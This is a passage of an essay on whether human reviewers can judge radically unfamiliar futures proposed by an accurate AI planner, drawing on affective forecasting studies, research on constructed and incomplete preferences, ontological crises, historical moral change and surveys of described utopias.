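People slightly overestimated their feelings for the next day, by about 3 points for positive feelings and 6 for negative ones, compared with the average of that day's ratings. Their forecasts for the whole week were about as accurate for positive feelings but much worse for negative ones. They predicted negative feelings of about 40, but the average rating during the week was 24. At the end of the week, they remembered their negative feelings as about 32. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections may resemble each other because both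 draw on memory. If so, people's later approval of an outcome may also differ from how they felt while living through it.

People could predict, to a limited extent, how the next day would compare with their usual. When they forecast a day 10 points better than usual, their ratings that day averaged between 2 and 3 points above usual.

In the second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni named the event they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel. They did this each morning for two weeks, and rated the event again in the evening. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated how bad they would feel by 0.16 and underestimated how good they would feel by 0.15. Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate forecasters in everyday life. That seems fair, but people usually know roughly what tomorrow will contain, and they have had many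 similar days to learn from.

### Are transformative events harder to predict?

The philosophers Mathony and Messerli (2022) tested Paul's argument most directly, in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. They took the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected and classed an event as transformative if it met both parts of Paul's definition, and as non-transformative if it met neither. After excluding studies that asked about particular emotions instead of happiness, and others that didn't fit, they had 4 studies of transformative events with 926 participants and 44 studies of non-transformative events with 4,104.

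Forecasts were about equally wrong for transformative events and for the rest, with average effect sizes, weighted by sample size, of 0.71 and 0.70. Mathony and Messerli ignored the direction of each error so that underestimates would not cancel out overestimates. A further test indicated that any true difference was smaller than 0.24, the threshold they had chosen for a difference that matters. They conclude that if they have measured the right thing, Paul's main argument is mistaken.

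The statistics are weaker than they look. The reported test has 2,367 degrees of freedom, which is possible only if it treats people rather than studies as the observations. But the uncertainty is mostly about how forecasting errors vary from one event to another, and only four studies of transformative events provide evidence about this. Individual studies in the original collection had effect sizes from about zero to 2.15, so replacing one of the four could have moved the average by a few tenths. The same effect size of 0.7 would also represent a larger raw error for transformative events if people's reactions to them vary more widely, because effect sizes are measured in standard deviations.

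Happiness also differs from value, so Mathony and Messerli have to assume that a higher happiness rating reflects a higher subjective value in Paul's sense. Paul's own book gives some support for this, because she treats survey evidence that parents are less happy as evidence that parenthood has lower subjective value. Mathony and Messerli leave out the value of discovery, which they think people can judge without imagining the experience. They admit they can't rule out that participants based their forecasts on how other people usually react, in which case the studies would not have tested imagination at all.

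Even if happiness ratings track subjective value, they reflect the standards people hold when they give them. Suppose someone correctly predicts that after a year in a strict religious order they would rate their life 8 out of 10. If they now believe the order's teachings are false, the prediction gives them little reason to join. Mathony and Messerli's result is therefore some evidence against the claim that people are especially bad at predicting how they will feel after a transformation, but very little evidence that they can judge whether to want it.

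### What people living with a disability report

People without a disability tend to rate life with one as worse than disabled people rate their own lives. In 2005, Riis and colleagues investigated why by studying people with kidney failure who were on dialysis. They sampled the moods of patients and healthy people during their daily lives and found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people asked to imagine being on dialysis did not predict this.

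Some of the gap in overall ratings might come from how people use the scale, if a patient's 7 out of 10 means "good, considering". This is less of a concern when researchers ask patients about their mood at that moment. It is harder to tell whether the patients' contentment shows that dialysis doesn't make their lives much worse. They may have *adaptive preferences*, which people form because their circumstances give them few options, and a contented patient can still reasonably want a transplant.

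But another study in Levine and colleagues' collection, by Smith and colleagues, found that patients with kidney failure overestimated how much a transplant would improve their quality of life, with an effect size of 0.84. Afterwards, they also remembered the improvement as larger than it was. This suggests that people can know from experience what a change is like and still be wrong about how much better off it made them.

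Outsiders sometimes err towards optimism. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) argues that people underestimate the importance of conditions that are hard to adapt to and hard to imagine, and names mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples. It recommends that researchers rely on how people rate their own lives instead of guessing.

People can predict their feelings about an experience more accurately if they learn how someone else felt about it. In a 2009 study, Gilbert and others asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some women saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The women who saw the other woman's rating predicted more accurately, although most participants thought the photograph and profile would be more useful. In a discussion on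 the Effective Altruism Forum, Coleman says that most attempts to correct forecasting errors have failed, and recommends asking people who have already been in the situation.

A speed date doesn't change a woman's values, so another woman's rating is probably a fair guide to how she would judge the date. Reports from Paul's vampires could also help a human predict how being a vampire would feel, but they would not settle whether to become one, because the change would alter that human's values.

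### Forecasts about a world with no inhabitants yet

Nobody lives in the shared-memory world, so the reviewers can't ask anyone what it is like. But they can ask the planner, which we assume predicts people's feelings accurately. On the narrow question of how people would feel, the reviewers should therefore use the planner's forecast instead of their own, much as the other woman's rating should replace a guess based on a photograph.

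The research also gives reviewers some reason to distrust their first reactions. Focalism probably applies fully, because a reviewer will picture a stranger's memories arriving in their head and forget the meals, work and arguments that would fill most of a day under the plan. They will also tend to overlook how quickly people might get used to it. Both errors would make the plan seem worse to those who fear it and better to those who are drawn to it.

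Toning down every predicted reaction would be too crude, though, because people sometimes underestimate their feelings. In *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, Dolan (2024) reports that Donald Trump's supporters who held especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden felt more strongly after the election than they had forecast. Moeck and colleagues cite other studies in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to strangers and how bad they would feel when others excluded them. Sharing memories could involve much contact with strangers, and refusing could leave a person badly excluded, so reviewers might underestimate both the appeal of the practice and the pressure to take part.

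People's best forecasts may also transfer least well to unfamiliar outcomes. Levine and colleagues suggest that people can predict how intensely they will feel about an event because they remember similar events, and they remember the peak of an old feeling better than its length. A voter can draw on earlier elections and a student on earlier exams, but a reviewer has no memory of anything much like receiving another person's childhood. Accurate forecasts about elections and grades are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer could predict their feelings about such an outcome.

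Reviewers would also need to forecast how their own character and outlook might change, which most of these studies did not ask about. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) did test forecasts of changes in enduring psychological traits as well as feelings. But the shared-memory plan would change people's families and private thoughts, which an election does not.

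## Whether human preferences cover radically new worlds

Researchers can check an affective forecast by measuring the feeling when it occurs. It is less clear how anyone could check a reviewer's preference about the shared-memory plan. If she says she doesn't know whether she wants that world, her preference may be *hidden*, meaning she already has one but hasn't found out what it is. It may be *unformed*, meaning she has none yet, but more experience or thought would lead her to a particular one. Or it may be *unsettled*, meaning she would eventually form one, but which one depends on accidents such as whose argument she hears first.

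### Hidden, unformed or unsettled

Hidden preferences are common in matters of taste. *Preference Discovery* describes a woman who underrated celeriac until someone got her to try it, and who might otherwise never have eaten it. In the paper's experiment, researchers assigned participants preferences over fictitious goods and left them to find out by trial what they liked. Participants discovered most of these preferences but not all, and they tried fewer new goods as time went on. They certainly had preferences to discover because the researchers had assigned them, but nobody has assigned preferences to the reviewers, who may have none to discover.

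People can also form preferences where they had none. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, paid 84 students to listen to annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the points earned for listening. Hardly anyone has experience of choosing between such noises. Some students first read descriptions of them, some also listened, and others chose between pairs. Preferences stabilised fastest among students whose early choices involved real trade-offs.

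Even a stable preference could depend on which options a person tried first. *Path dependent preferences* reports four studies in which people whose first experiences went well searched less and tried only a narrow range of alternatives. Someone who starts with different options might settle on one of those just as firmly.

The best evidence of unsettled preferences comes from groups. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) surveyed Democrats and Republicans in ten separate online "worlds" about 20 issues, chosen because people had few existing opinions on them. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. On 13 of the 20 issues, the parties swapped sides between one world and another. The first ten answers in a world predicted how the parties would later divide there with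 a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.18 for answers from people who couldn't see what others had said.

These participants answered an online survey with little at stake, and the question reminded them of their party. They might have abandoned their answers after an hour's thought. But when a panel reviews an unfamiliar plan, someone will also speak first, and the members will know which side their friends are on.

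To tell the three positions apart, researchers would need to start the same reviewer several times from different points and see where she ends up:

| Preference | First answers | Answers after experience | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Scattered around one answer | Stable | Same answer |
| Unformed | Little pattern | Stable | Same answer |
| Unsettled | Little pattern | Stable | Different answers |

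Nobody can rerun a person's life to see whether she would judge a plan the same way each time, but an accurate planner could predict the results. If the reviewer would reach the same verdict however the plan was introduced, it would matter little to her whether her preference had been hidden or unformed, since the planner could tell her the verdict either way. If her verdict would vary with the introduction, the planner could only tell her which introduction would lead to which verdict, and it would still have to choose one.

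### Preferences that change with the question

The case that people build many preferences on the spot began with experiments on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later name a price for each. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a repeat of the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average:

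$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times 12-\tfrac{1}{12}\times 24 = 9 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{2}{12}\times 79-\tfrac{10}{12}\times 5 = 9$$

About half the gamblers chose the safer bet over the long shot, but 87% of that half then asked a higher price for the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding by testing for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted.

A likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the money. People start from the prize and adjust downwards too little. When some of the prizes were things like a cinema pass instead of cash, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic reports a similar shift in a question about road safety. When asked to choose between two programmes, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive,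 and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

Slovic concludes that in complex and unfamiliar decisions, people construct an answer from whatever reasons the question brings to mind rather than consult a "master list" of preferences. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who concluded that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create the preferences on which their consent is based. An honest planner that answers reviewers' questions would be in the doctor's position, and it would be far better at explaining.

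### What stays stable

One reply is that these experiments test choices where people's values give little guidance. The two casino bets had the same average payoff, so a small nudge could change which one people chose. It doesn't follow that people have no firm values.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, give good evidence for this reply, although they believe that people construct their preferences. They describe a study that asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was compared with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same multipliers. For example, they rated an alcohol-caused death 0.91 times as serious as the larger sum and 0.89 times as serious as the smaller one. The two groups' average multipliers had a correlation of 0.94 across the 34 causes,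 but the dollar values they implied differed by a factor of 100. People apparently had a reliable sense of which deaths were worse, but not of what any of them was worth in money.

Gregory and colleagues recommend that researchers who survey such values work as "architects" instead of "archaeologists", by finding out which aspects of a decision matter to people and then helping them build an overall judgment from those aspects.

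Experience can also remove inconsistencies. Slovic cites two experiments that finally eliminated the gambling reversals by using markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But reviewers of a sixty-year programme decide only once, with no feedback beforehand. The penalties may also have made people consistent without showing which of two consistent rankings they had held from the start.

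The reply seems right about general values. Reviewers will still care about suffering, companionship and freedom however someone phrases the question. But the phrasing changes how much of one value they would give up for another, and they have to decide that to judge the shared-memory plan.

### When the categories no longer fit

Even a firm value can fail to apply if the world stops containing the thing it is about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem, using *ontology* to mean an agent's model of what exists. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its predictions improve, but its goal refers to things that may not appear in its new model.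 De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

His proposed repair is to translate. If $U_0$ gives the value of each state $o$ in the old model, and $\phi(o \mid s)$ is the probability that a new state $s$ corresponds to $o$, then the agent can value the new state as

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

A computer program searches for the translation between an agent's old and new models of the world that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. De Blanc tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent at first believes the corridor has four locations, then learns that it has five. The program matches the new right end with the old one, so the agent still goes there, as most people would think it should.

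The middle of the new corridor is harder to translate. The program treats it as about half the old second location and half the old third, so an agent that wanted to stand in the second location would value the new middle at about 0.5. That number comes entirely from the translation, because the agent's original preferences didn't cover half-reaching its goal.

de Blanc notes that people face such crises too. The reviewers' version is worse in one respect. His agent gets a better model of a world that hasn't changed, so both models have to fit the same observations, and this ties the translation down. The shared-memory plan would change the world itself.

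When someone dies today, their experience ends, their memories are lost and their friends lose their company. These losses nearly always come together, so people rarely have to decide how much each contributes to making death bad. In the shared-memory world, a person's body could die while thousands of living people remembered that person's childhood in the first person. If the planner forecasts that deaths will fall by 90%, the reviewers need to ask what it counts as a death.

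The features that define a "family" could also stop occurring together. A family today usually combines descent, care and a history that outsiders don't share. After memory exchange, outsiders could share all of that history, and a daughter could remember her own birth as her mother experienced it. The meaning of "person" could become unclear too, because two people who hold all of each other's memories might count as two people with no privacy or as one person with two bodies. Davidad's rule against raising anyone's chance of dying can't be applied until someone decides which they are.

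Reviewers can follow Gregory and colleagues' advice and evaluate the parts separately. They might be confident that it is good for experience to continue and for friends to keep each other's company. But they would then need to decide how much weight to give each part, which they have never had to do because the parts had always occurred together.

### Verdicts without a complete ranking

Economists have a way to represent a person whose values leave such weights open. Instead of one utility function, they give her a set $\mathcal{U}$ of admissible ones, each a way of completing her values that she has no reason to rule out. She prefers $A$ to $B$ only if no function in the set puts $B$ higher and at least one puts $A$ higher:

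$$A \succ B \iff u(A)\ge u(B)\ \text{for all } u\in\mathcal{U},\ \text{and } u(A)>u(B)\ \text{for some } u\in\mathcal{U}$$

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that, under a technical condition on the prizes, a set of utility functions can represent any preferences over gambles that satisfy all the usual axioms except completeness.

Suppose the status quo scores 0 for a reviewer and the shared-memory world scores $20-25w$, where $w$ is the weight she gives to the loss of private minds. If she can't rule out any weight between 0 and 1, the new world could score anywhere from −5 to +20. Some of these weights put it above the status quo and others below, so she has no preference between the two.

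Now suppose the planner improves the plan, perhaps by curing one more disease, and this adds 1 point to its score on every function. The new world scores between −4 and +21. She would prefer the improved plan to the original, but she still can't rank either against the status quo. The improvement would have to add 5 points to raise the lowest score to 0.

In a tie, by contrast, both worlds would score 0 on every function, and any improvement to one, however small, would make it preferable. Philosophers use this difference to argue that some options are neither better, worse nor equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but that seems wrong.

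Not everyone accepts the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that one career really is better and people just can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, blame vagueness in the word "better", which would have borderline cases much as "bald" does. Ruth Chang thinks that such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls *on a par*, as Mozart and Michelangelo might be in creativity. An accurate planner may be able to help if the explanation is ignorance, but more facts might never produce a ranking if it is vagueness or parity.

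Averaging over the possible weights makes sense if one weight is correct and the reviewer is unsure which, as when someone assigns probabilities to how good vampire life would be for them. In that case, if every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the new world has an expected score of 7.5 and she should approve it. But if her preference is unsettled, there is no correct weight to assign probabilities to, and the average of 7.5 leaves out the fact that she could just as well have come to reject the plan.

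When a panel ranks neither of two options higher, a series of decisions can leave it with a worse plan than one it rejected. It might drop the improved plan for the status quo because it ranks neither higher, then later approve the original plan over the status quo for the same reason. It would then have the original plan, which is worse than the improved one on every function in the set. The panel can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down.

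John Wentworth takes the objection further in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones that do strictly better even by its original standards. That may be a good reason for reviewers to fill in some gaps, but it gives them no reason to decide for or against private minds when they do.

Software that learns from people's judgments can also erase the gaps. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley points out that when a person can't say which of two outcomes is better, existing systems treat the answer as uninformative or as a sign that the two are about equally good. He wants AI systems to be able to record that the person is torn. He admits that it is hard to know how to act then, and suggests doing nothing, choosing at random, asking for human supervision or searching for a clearly better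 option. Human supervision doesn't help if the supervisors are torn too. Searching for a better option is more promising, because the reviewers could tell the planner which weights produce the −5 and ask for a plan that does better under those weights.

The same approach extends to panels. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) develop a criterion for social welfare that uses a set of evaluation functions. They have climate policy and pandemics in mind, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. A panel could pool its members' functions and approve only what all of the functions support. A more varied panel would reach fewer verdicts.

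Real preferences may also be messier than these models allow. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds signs in experimental data that people's preferences are both incomplete and cyclic, with $A$ preferred to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. A set of utility functions can represent incompleteness but not cycles. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows both.

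### Valuing what nobody has thought of

So far the reviewer has had a description of the outcome, but she may not yet be able to conceive of some of its consequences. In an overview of the debate about L. A. Paul's argument, Villiger (2024) points to work by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson on how to act rationally given *awareness growth*, which is becoming aware of possibilities one hadn't conceived of before.

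One method is to add a catch-all outcome $c$, "something I haven't thought of", to the list of known outcomes $K$:

$$EV(a)=\sum_{o\in K}p(o\mid a)\,v(o)+p(c\mid a)\,v(c)$$

Someone who has moved before can't list everything that might happen if she moves abroad, but she remembers how past surprises turned out. She might give a 75% chance to the outcomes she can list, with an average value of 6, and a 25% chance to something else, which she values at 2. The move's expected value is then $0.75\times 6+0.25\times 2=5$.

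For this to work, her earlier surprises must resemble the ones to come, and she must have judged them by standards she still accepts. The values she gave to the outcomes she has already listed must also stay the same as she learns more. These assumptions are reasonable for a move abroad, since she will probably still know what a good job is when she gets there.

This is much less reasonable for a whole world. A person has been surprised many times, but humanity has had only one history, with few changes as deep as the loss of private minds. The people who judge those changes also grew up with the results. The values of the listed outcomes can't be assumed to stay fixed either, because they change with the world. For example, "a long life" was on the reviewers' list from the beginning, but it means something different once death is no longer a single event.

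The catch-all also holds most of the probability. Suppose the outcomes that a reviewer can evaluate have an average value of 6 but only a 10% chance of occurring, and the rest could be worth anything from −5 to +20. The plan's expected value then lies between −3.9 and 18.6, so she again can't tell whether the plan is desirable.

An accurate planner only partly solves this problem. It could name every outcome in advance, leaving almost nothing in the catch-all. But the reviewer could understand every sentence of that list and still lack the concepts to judge how desirable the outcomes are. If she asked the planner how people value these outcomes once they have the concepts, it would report the approval of people whom the plan had already changed.

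The method is more useful for some parts of the plan than for others. Life expectancy has already risen by decades, with consequences that few people foresaw, so reviewers have some basis for guessing how good or bad the surprises of much longer lives would be. They have no comparable record for exchanging memories.

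## Would people of past centuries have endorsed the present?

Reviewers can't observe a memory-sharing world, but they live in a world that people a few centuries ago would have found very strange. How those people would have judged today's world may show how far reviewers should trust their own reactions.

In *Eutopia is Scary*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin was clever and forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. People today underestimate this shock because the present seems normal to them. Yudkowsky expects a good future to shock them in the same way because it is better, even if it hides no dark secret.

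The thought experiment supports a short argument:

1. People of past centuries would have rejected much of today's world.
2. Today's world is better than theirs.
3. So when people reject a world they don't live in, this is weak evidence that the world is bad.

How weak it is depends on how often outsiders reject good worlds. Suppose they would reject 95% of bad unfamiliar worlds and 80% of good ones. If a plan seemed as likely to be good as bad, then learning that outsiders reject it raises the probability that it is bad to only

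$$\frac{0.95\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.5+0.80\times 0.5}\approx 0.54$$

Yudkowsky warns against concluding that a shocking world must be a good one, since most possible changes are for the worse. The economist Robin Hanson similarly suggests in *Fear Change* that people evolved to dislike change because so much of it came from mistakes and forgetting. If 90% of unfamiliar worlds are bad, learning that outsiders reject one raises the probability that it is bad only to 91%, but reviewers should already have been inclined to refuse it. A planner doesn't propose changes at random, though, so it is hard to say what probability reviewers should start with.

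### What people of the past rejected

We can't ask people of past centuries what they would have thought of the present, so we have to infer it from the views they recorded. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer collects past attitudes that would now shock most people, such as Aristotle's approval of wars to capture slaves. This shows only that Aristotle accepted slavery. He might still have approved of a world without it if someone had described it to him in detail.

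Another of Huemer's examples is closer to a judgment made in advance. The novelist Émile Zola called war "life itself" and asked whether the end of war would be the end of humanity. Wars still happen, but far fewer people now admire them, and many would call a leader who conquers his neighbours a criminal.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* presents casual sex as part of a nightmare. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky observes that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, and thinks the changes have been more good than bad. But monogamy has vanished from Huxley's world, whereas people who want it today rarely face pressure to give it up. So Huxley may have been right to reject the world he described, even though part of it became ordinary.

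Women's suffrage is a clearer case of a mistaken rejection. Huemer notes that even democracies barred women from voting, partly because they were thought inferior, and that this started to change around 1920. But women, half the adults affected, had no say in the decision to exclude them. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that liberal values spread partly because mistreated people fought for them, including women, black Americans and colonised peoples. Many of these people would have endorsed at least part of the present, so whether "the past" would have rejected today's world depends on whose views are counted.

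Hanson goes further in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, claiming that people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He offers no survey, and his two examples are nuclear power and human genetic engineering, which he says the public largely did refuse. This points to a bias in the evidence. Later generations can see whether people were right or wrong to reject a change only if it happened anyway, because nobody experiences the results of a change that was stopped.

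Hanson also suggests that progress happened partly because people did not know where it was heading. An accurate planner would remove that ignorance, so the people reviewing its plans might refuse the kinds of changes that earlier generations made without foreseeing the results.

### Whether the present is better

The second premise seems obvious for some parts of life. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) lists declines in absolute poverty, violence, child mortality, and the frequency and deadliness of famines. Huemer reports that Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Franklin could welcome all of this with the values he already had.

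Even so, the overall verdict is uncertain. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms every year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. They add that many earlier moral outlooks would condemn the present for other reasons, such as its sexual behaviour or its loss of honour and respect for elders.

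Another weakness of the argument from past disapproval is that its two premises, that the present is better and that people of the past would have rejected it, are true of different changes. The present is most clearly better in health, food and safety, but people of the past would have endorsed those improvements. They would have objected most to changes in religion, sex and authority, where the claim that the present is better usually relies on present values. The argument needs examples of changes that people of the past would have rejected but that were improvements by a standard the changes didn't themselves produce. The abolition of slavery is one example, because slaves had reasons to want it that didn't depend on anyone's values changing first, but other examples are harder to find.

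### Values that approve of themselves

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes how a society could seem to be improving when it isn't. He imagines scoring every culture from −1 to +1 on each of 26 values, such as racial equality and sexual purity. On his *random walk theory*, the scores wander over time with no tendency to improve. People endorse whatever values they end up with, so they see earlier values as worse.

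A small calculation shows how convincing this illusion would be. Suppose each score moves up or down by 0.1 at random every century, and ignore the ends of the scale. If we square the change in each score and add up the results, the expected distance between a culture's values now and its values $k$ centuries ago is

$$26\times 0.1^2\times k = 0.26k$$

The formula gives 1.3 for five centuries ago and 0.26 for one century ago, so history appears to move steadily towards the values people hold today. It would appear to do so whatever values the walk had led to. The formula also works forwards, so an honest forecast of the next five centuries would look like a decline of 1.3. On this theory, reviewers should expect to dislike the values of the distant future even if those values are no worse than their own.

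Under Schwitzgebel's alternative, the *arc of history theory*, values slowly tend to improve. He proposes testing the two theories by surveying moral values across many cultures over centuries or millennia. If there is an arc, cultures far from the best values should drift towards them, and cultures that reach them should tend to keep them. One reader replied that a random walk with momentum would also look like an arc, because a trend that began by chance would keep going. Schwitzgebel agrees that this is a problem within a single culture and thinks comparisons between cultures would be a better test.

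Huemer thinks history already rules out a random walk. Over centuries and in nearly every country, attitudes to slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and colonialism have all moved in a liberal direction, by which he means towards treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. He is a moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are objectively true and that people can know some of them. His explanation for the trend is that liberal values are correct and societies are gradually discovering them, much as astronomers in different countries came to agree on how the Earth formed. In that case, people today would have some authority to judge the past, because they would know more.

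In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson replies that rational learning shouldn't produce a steady trend. If $v_t$ is a learner's best estimate at time $t$, then

$$E[v_{t+1}\mid \text{everything known at } t]=v_t$$

An ideal learner who could foresee that the next century's evidence would make them more liberal should become more liberal now. But Huemer needs to assume only that people slowly overcome biases from their genes and culture, which could well produce a trend toward liberal views.

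Hanson's stronger objection is that wealth explains the trend better. National values vary along two main dimensions, one of which closely follows average national wealth. Countries move along that dimension as they get richer, and move unusually far when their wealth jumps. Huemer had argued that aristocrats were rich and secure without being liberal. Hanson answers that a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's. For example, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones.

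Cofnas offers another explanation that doesn't depend on moral truth. Most people dislike being abused by those in power, so they demand better treatment when they can. People also empathise more as societies become safer. He concludes that convergence on liberal values does not by itself support either moral realism or anti-realism. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that history fits anti-realism better.

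This gives us less reason to infer from the spread of liberal values that they are true, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. The same doubt applies to any later approval of the shared-memory plan.

Karnofsky takes a position between these two sides in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. He doubts that morality is objective but still cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more. He counts a change as progress only if it comes from better knowledge and reasoning, or if a person has some other good reason to call it progress. Under this definition later values aren't automatically better, but reviewers would still have to recognise good reasons for values they don't yet hold.

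### Hanson on cultural drift

Values could also drift in ways that harm the societies that hold them. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that cultural evolution used to keep harmful norms in check. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed those whose norms served them badly. Today the world's elites share much of one culture, conditions change quickly, and cultures rarely die out, so harmful norms can spread widely and last. He thinks falling fertility is the most plausible example.

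This claim is about whether norms help a culture survive, not whether they are good. Hanson recognises the difference, but points out that people who want their descendants to achieve anything need those descendants to exist. He also admits that bringing back poverty, war and disease would do severe harm, so the old process is a poor standard for reviewers to restore. Still, his worry is a reason not to be reassured by worldwide agreement. If everyone adopted the shared-memory plan, no separate culture would remain whose success could show that sharing memories was a mistake.

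### How people rate described utopias

Nobody can survey people from the eighteenth century, but in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports asking several hundred living people online to rate descriptions of utopias, some of which he wrote himself. No full description averaged as high as 4 out of 5. Single properties scored much higher: "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5.

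Karnofsky argues that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. A world without conflict seems to offer little to hope for or overcome. A specific way of life suits only some people, so a world where everyone lives that way sounds forced. An invented world also leaves out many things that people value about their lives but can't easily name. In the novel *Walden Two*, people work about four hours a day, choose their workplace and spend the rest of their time on art or sport. Each detail sounds to Karnofsky like an improvement, but when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

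Full descriptions could also score worse than single properties for a simpler reason, even if nothing about them were alien. If a description has ten features and each independently puts off 10% of readers, only about 35% of readers ($0.9^{10}$) will like everything in it.

The survey is weak evidence about how people would judge a real future. Participants read short descriptions, and low scores may partly reflect how well those were written. An average just under 4 out of 5 isn't a rejection, and the ratings don't show whether participants would prefer that world to today's. Because the sample leaned heavily to the political left, Karnofsky was surprised that the best-scoring utopia was built around individual freedom, including the freedom to buy and sell anything, while one built around government did very badly.

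Reviewers of the shared-memory plan would probably show the same pattern, approving of centuries of life and high satisfaction separately but recoiling from the plan as a whole. Karnofsky attributes this pattern to the difficulty of describing utopia. He thinks a good future is still possible, partly because someone who lived through the changes one step at a time might accept them. But people who rate "no one goes hungry" don't have to consider what else would have to change to achieve it. A full description shows the drawbacks of those changes, so a lower score may be better informed.

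### Flaws that the inhabitants don't notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn of the opposite mistake, approving a world because everyone in it is content. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. This world could still lose most of its potential value. Its people might own digital minds and treat them badly, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. They might also fill the world with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter as much as pleasure.

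One flaw can do so much damage if the value of a future is a product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six factors, each scored between 0 and 1:

$$0.94\times 0.98\times 0.03\times 0.89\times 0.99\times 0.87\approx 0.021$$

The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is close to zero because one score is 0.03. If the factors should be averaged rather than multiplied, the same flaw removes at most a sixth of the total. Multiplying seems right for some goods, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony, but it is less clear that a world's lack of diversity would cancel the happiness of the people in it.

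Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" to mean a large loss compared with what was possible. The shared-memory world could be a catastrophe in this sense and still be far better than today. Reviewers might then reasonably approve it if the only alternative were the status quo. MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so he prefers to aim for *viatopia*, his term for a society able to guide itself towards them.

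Animals suffer most from farming, but they can't answer a survey about how well the world is going. Reviewers of the shared-memory plan could ask the planner whether its forecast of high satisfaction leaves anyone out, such as animals, digital minds, or dead people whose memories others carry.

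## Judging incomprehensible outcomes by measurable indicators

Reviewers who can't judge a whole world can still judge facts about it, such as how long people live. In Karnofsky's survey, single properties like "no one goes hungry" scored higher than any description of a complete utopia. This is one reason to evaluate a plan by its *indicators*, measurable quantities used in place of a direct judgment of whether the outcome is good. An accurate planner can also forecast them, and people who disagree about much else can read the same numbers.

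The shared-memory plan is excellent by the usual indicators. People live for centuries, few die each year, and most report high satisfaction. But none of these indicators measures the loss of private minds, which is a large part of why the reviewers hesitated.

### Getting what people can measure

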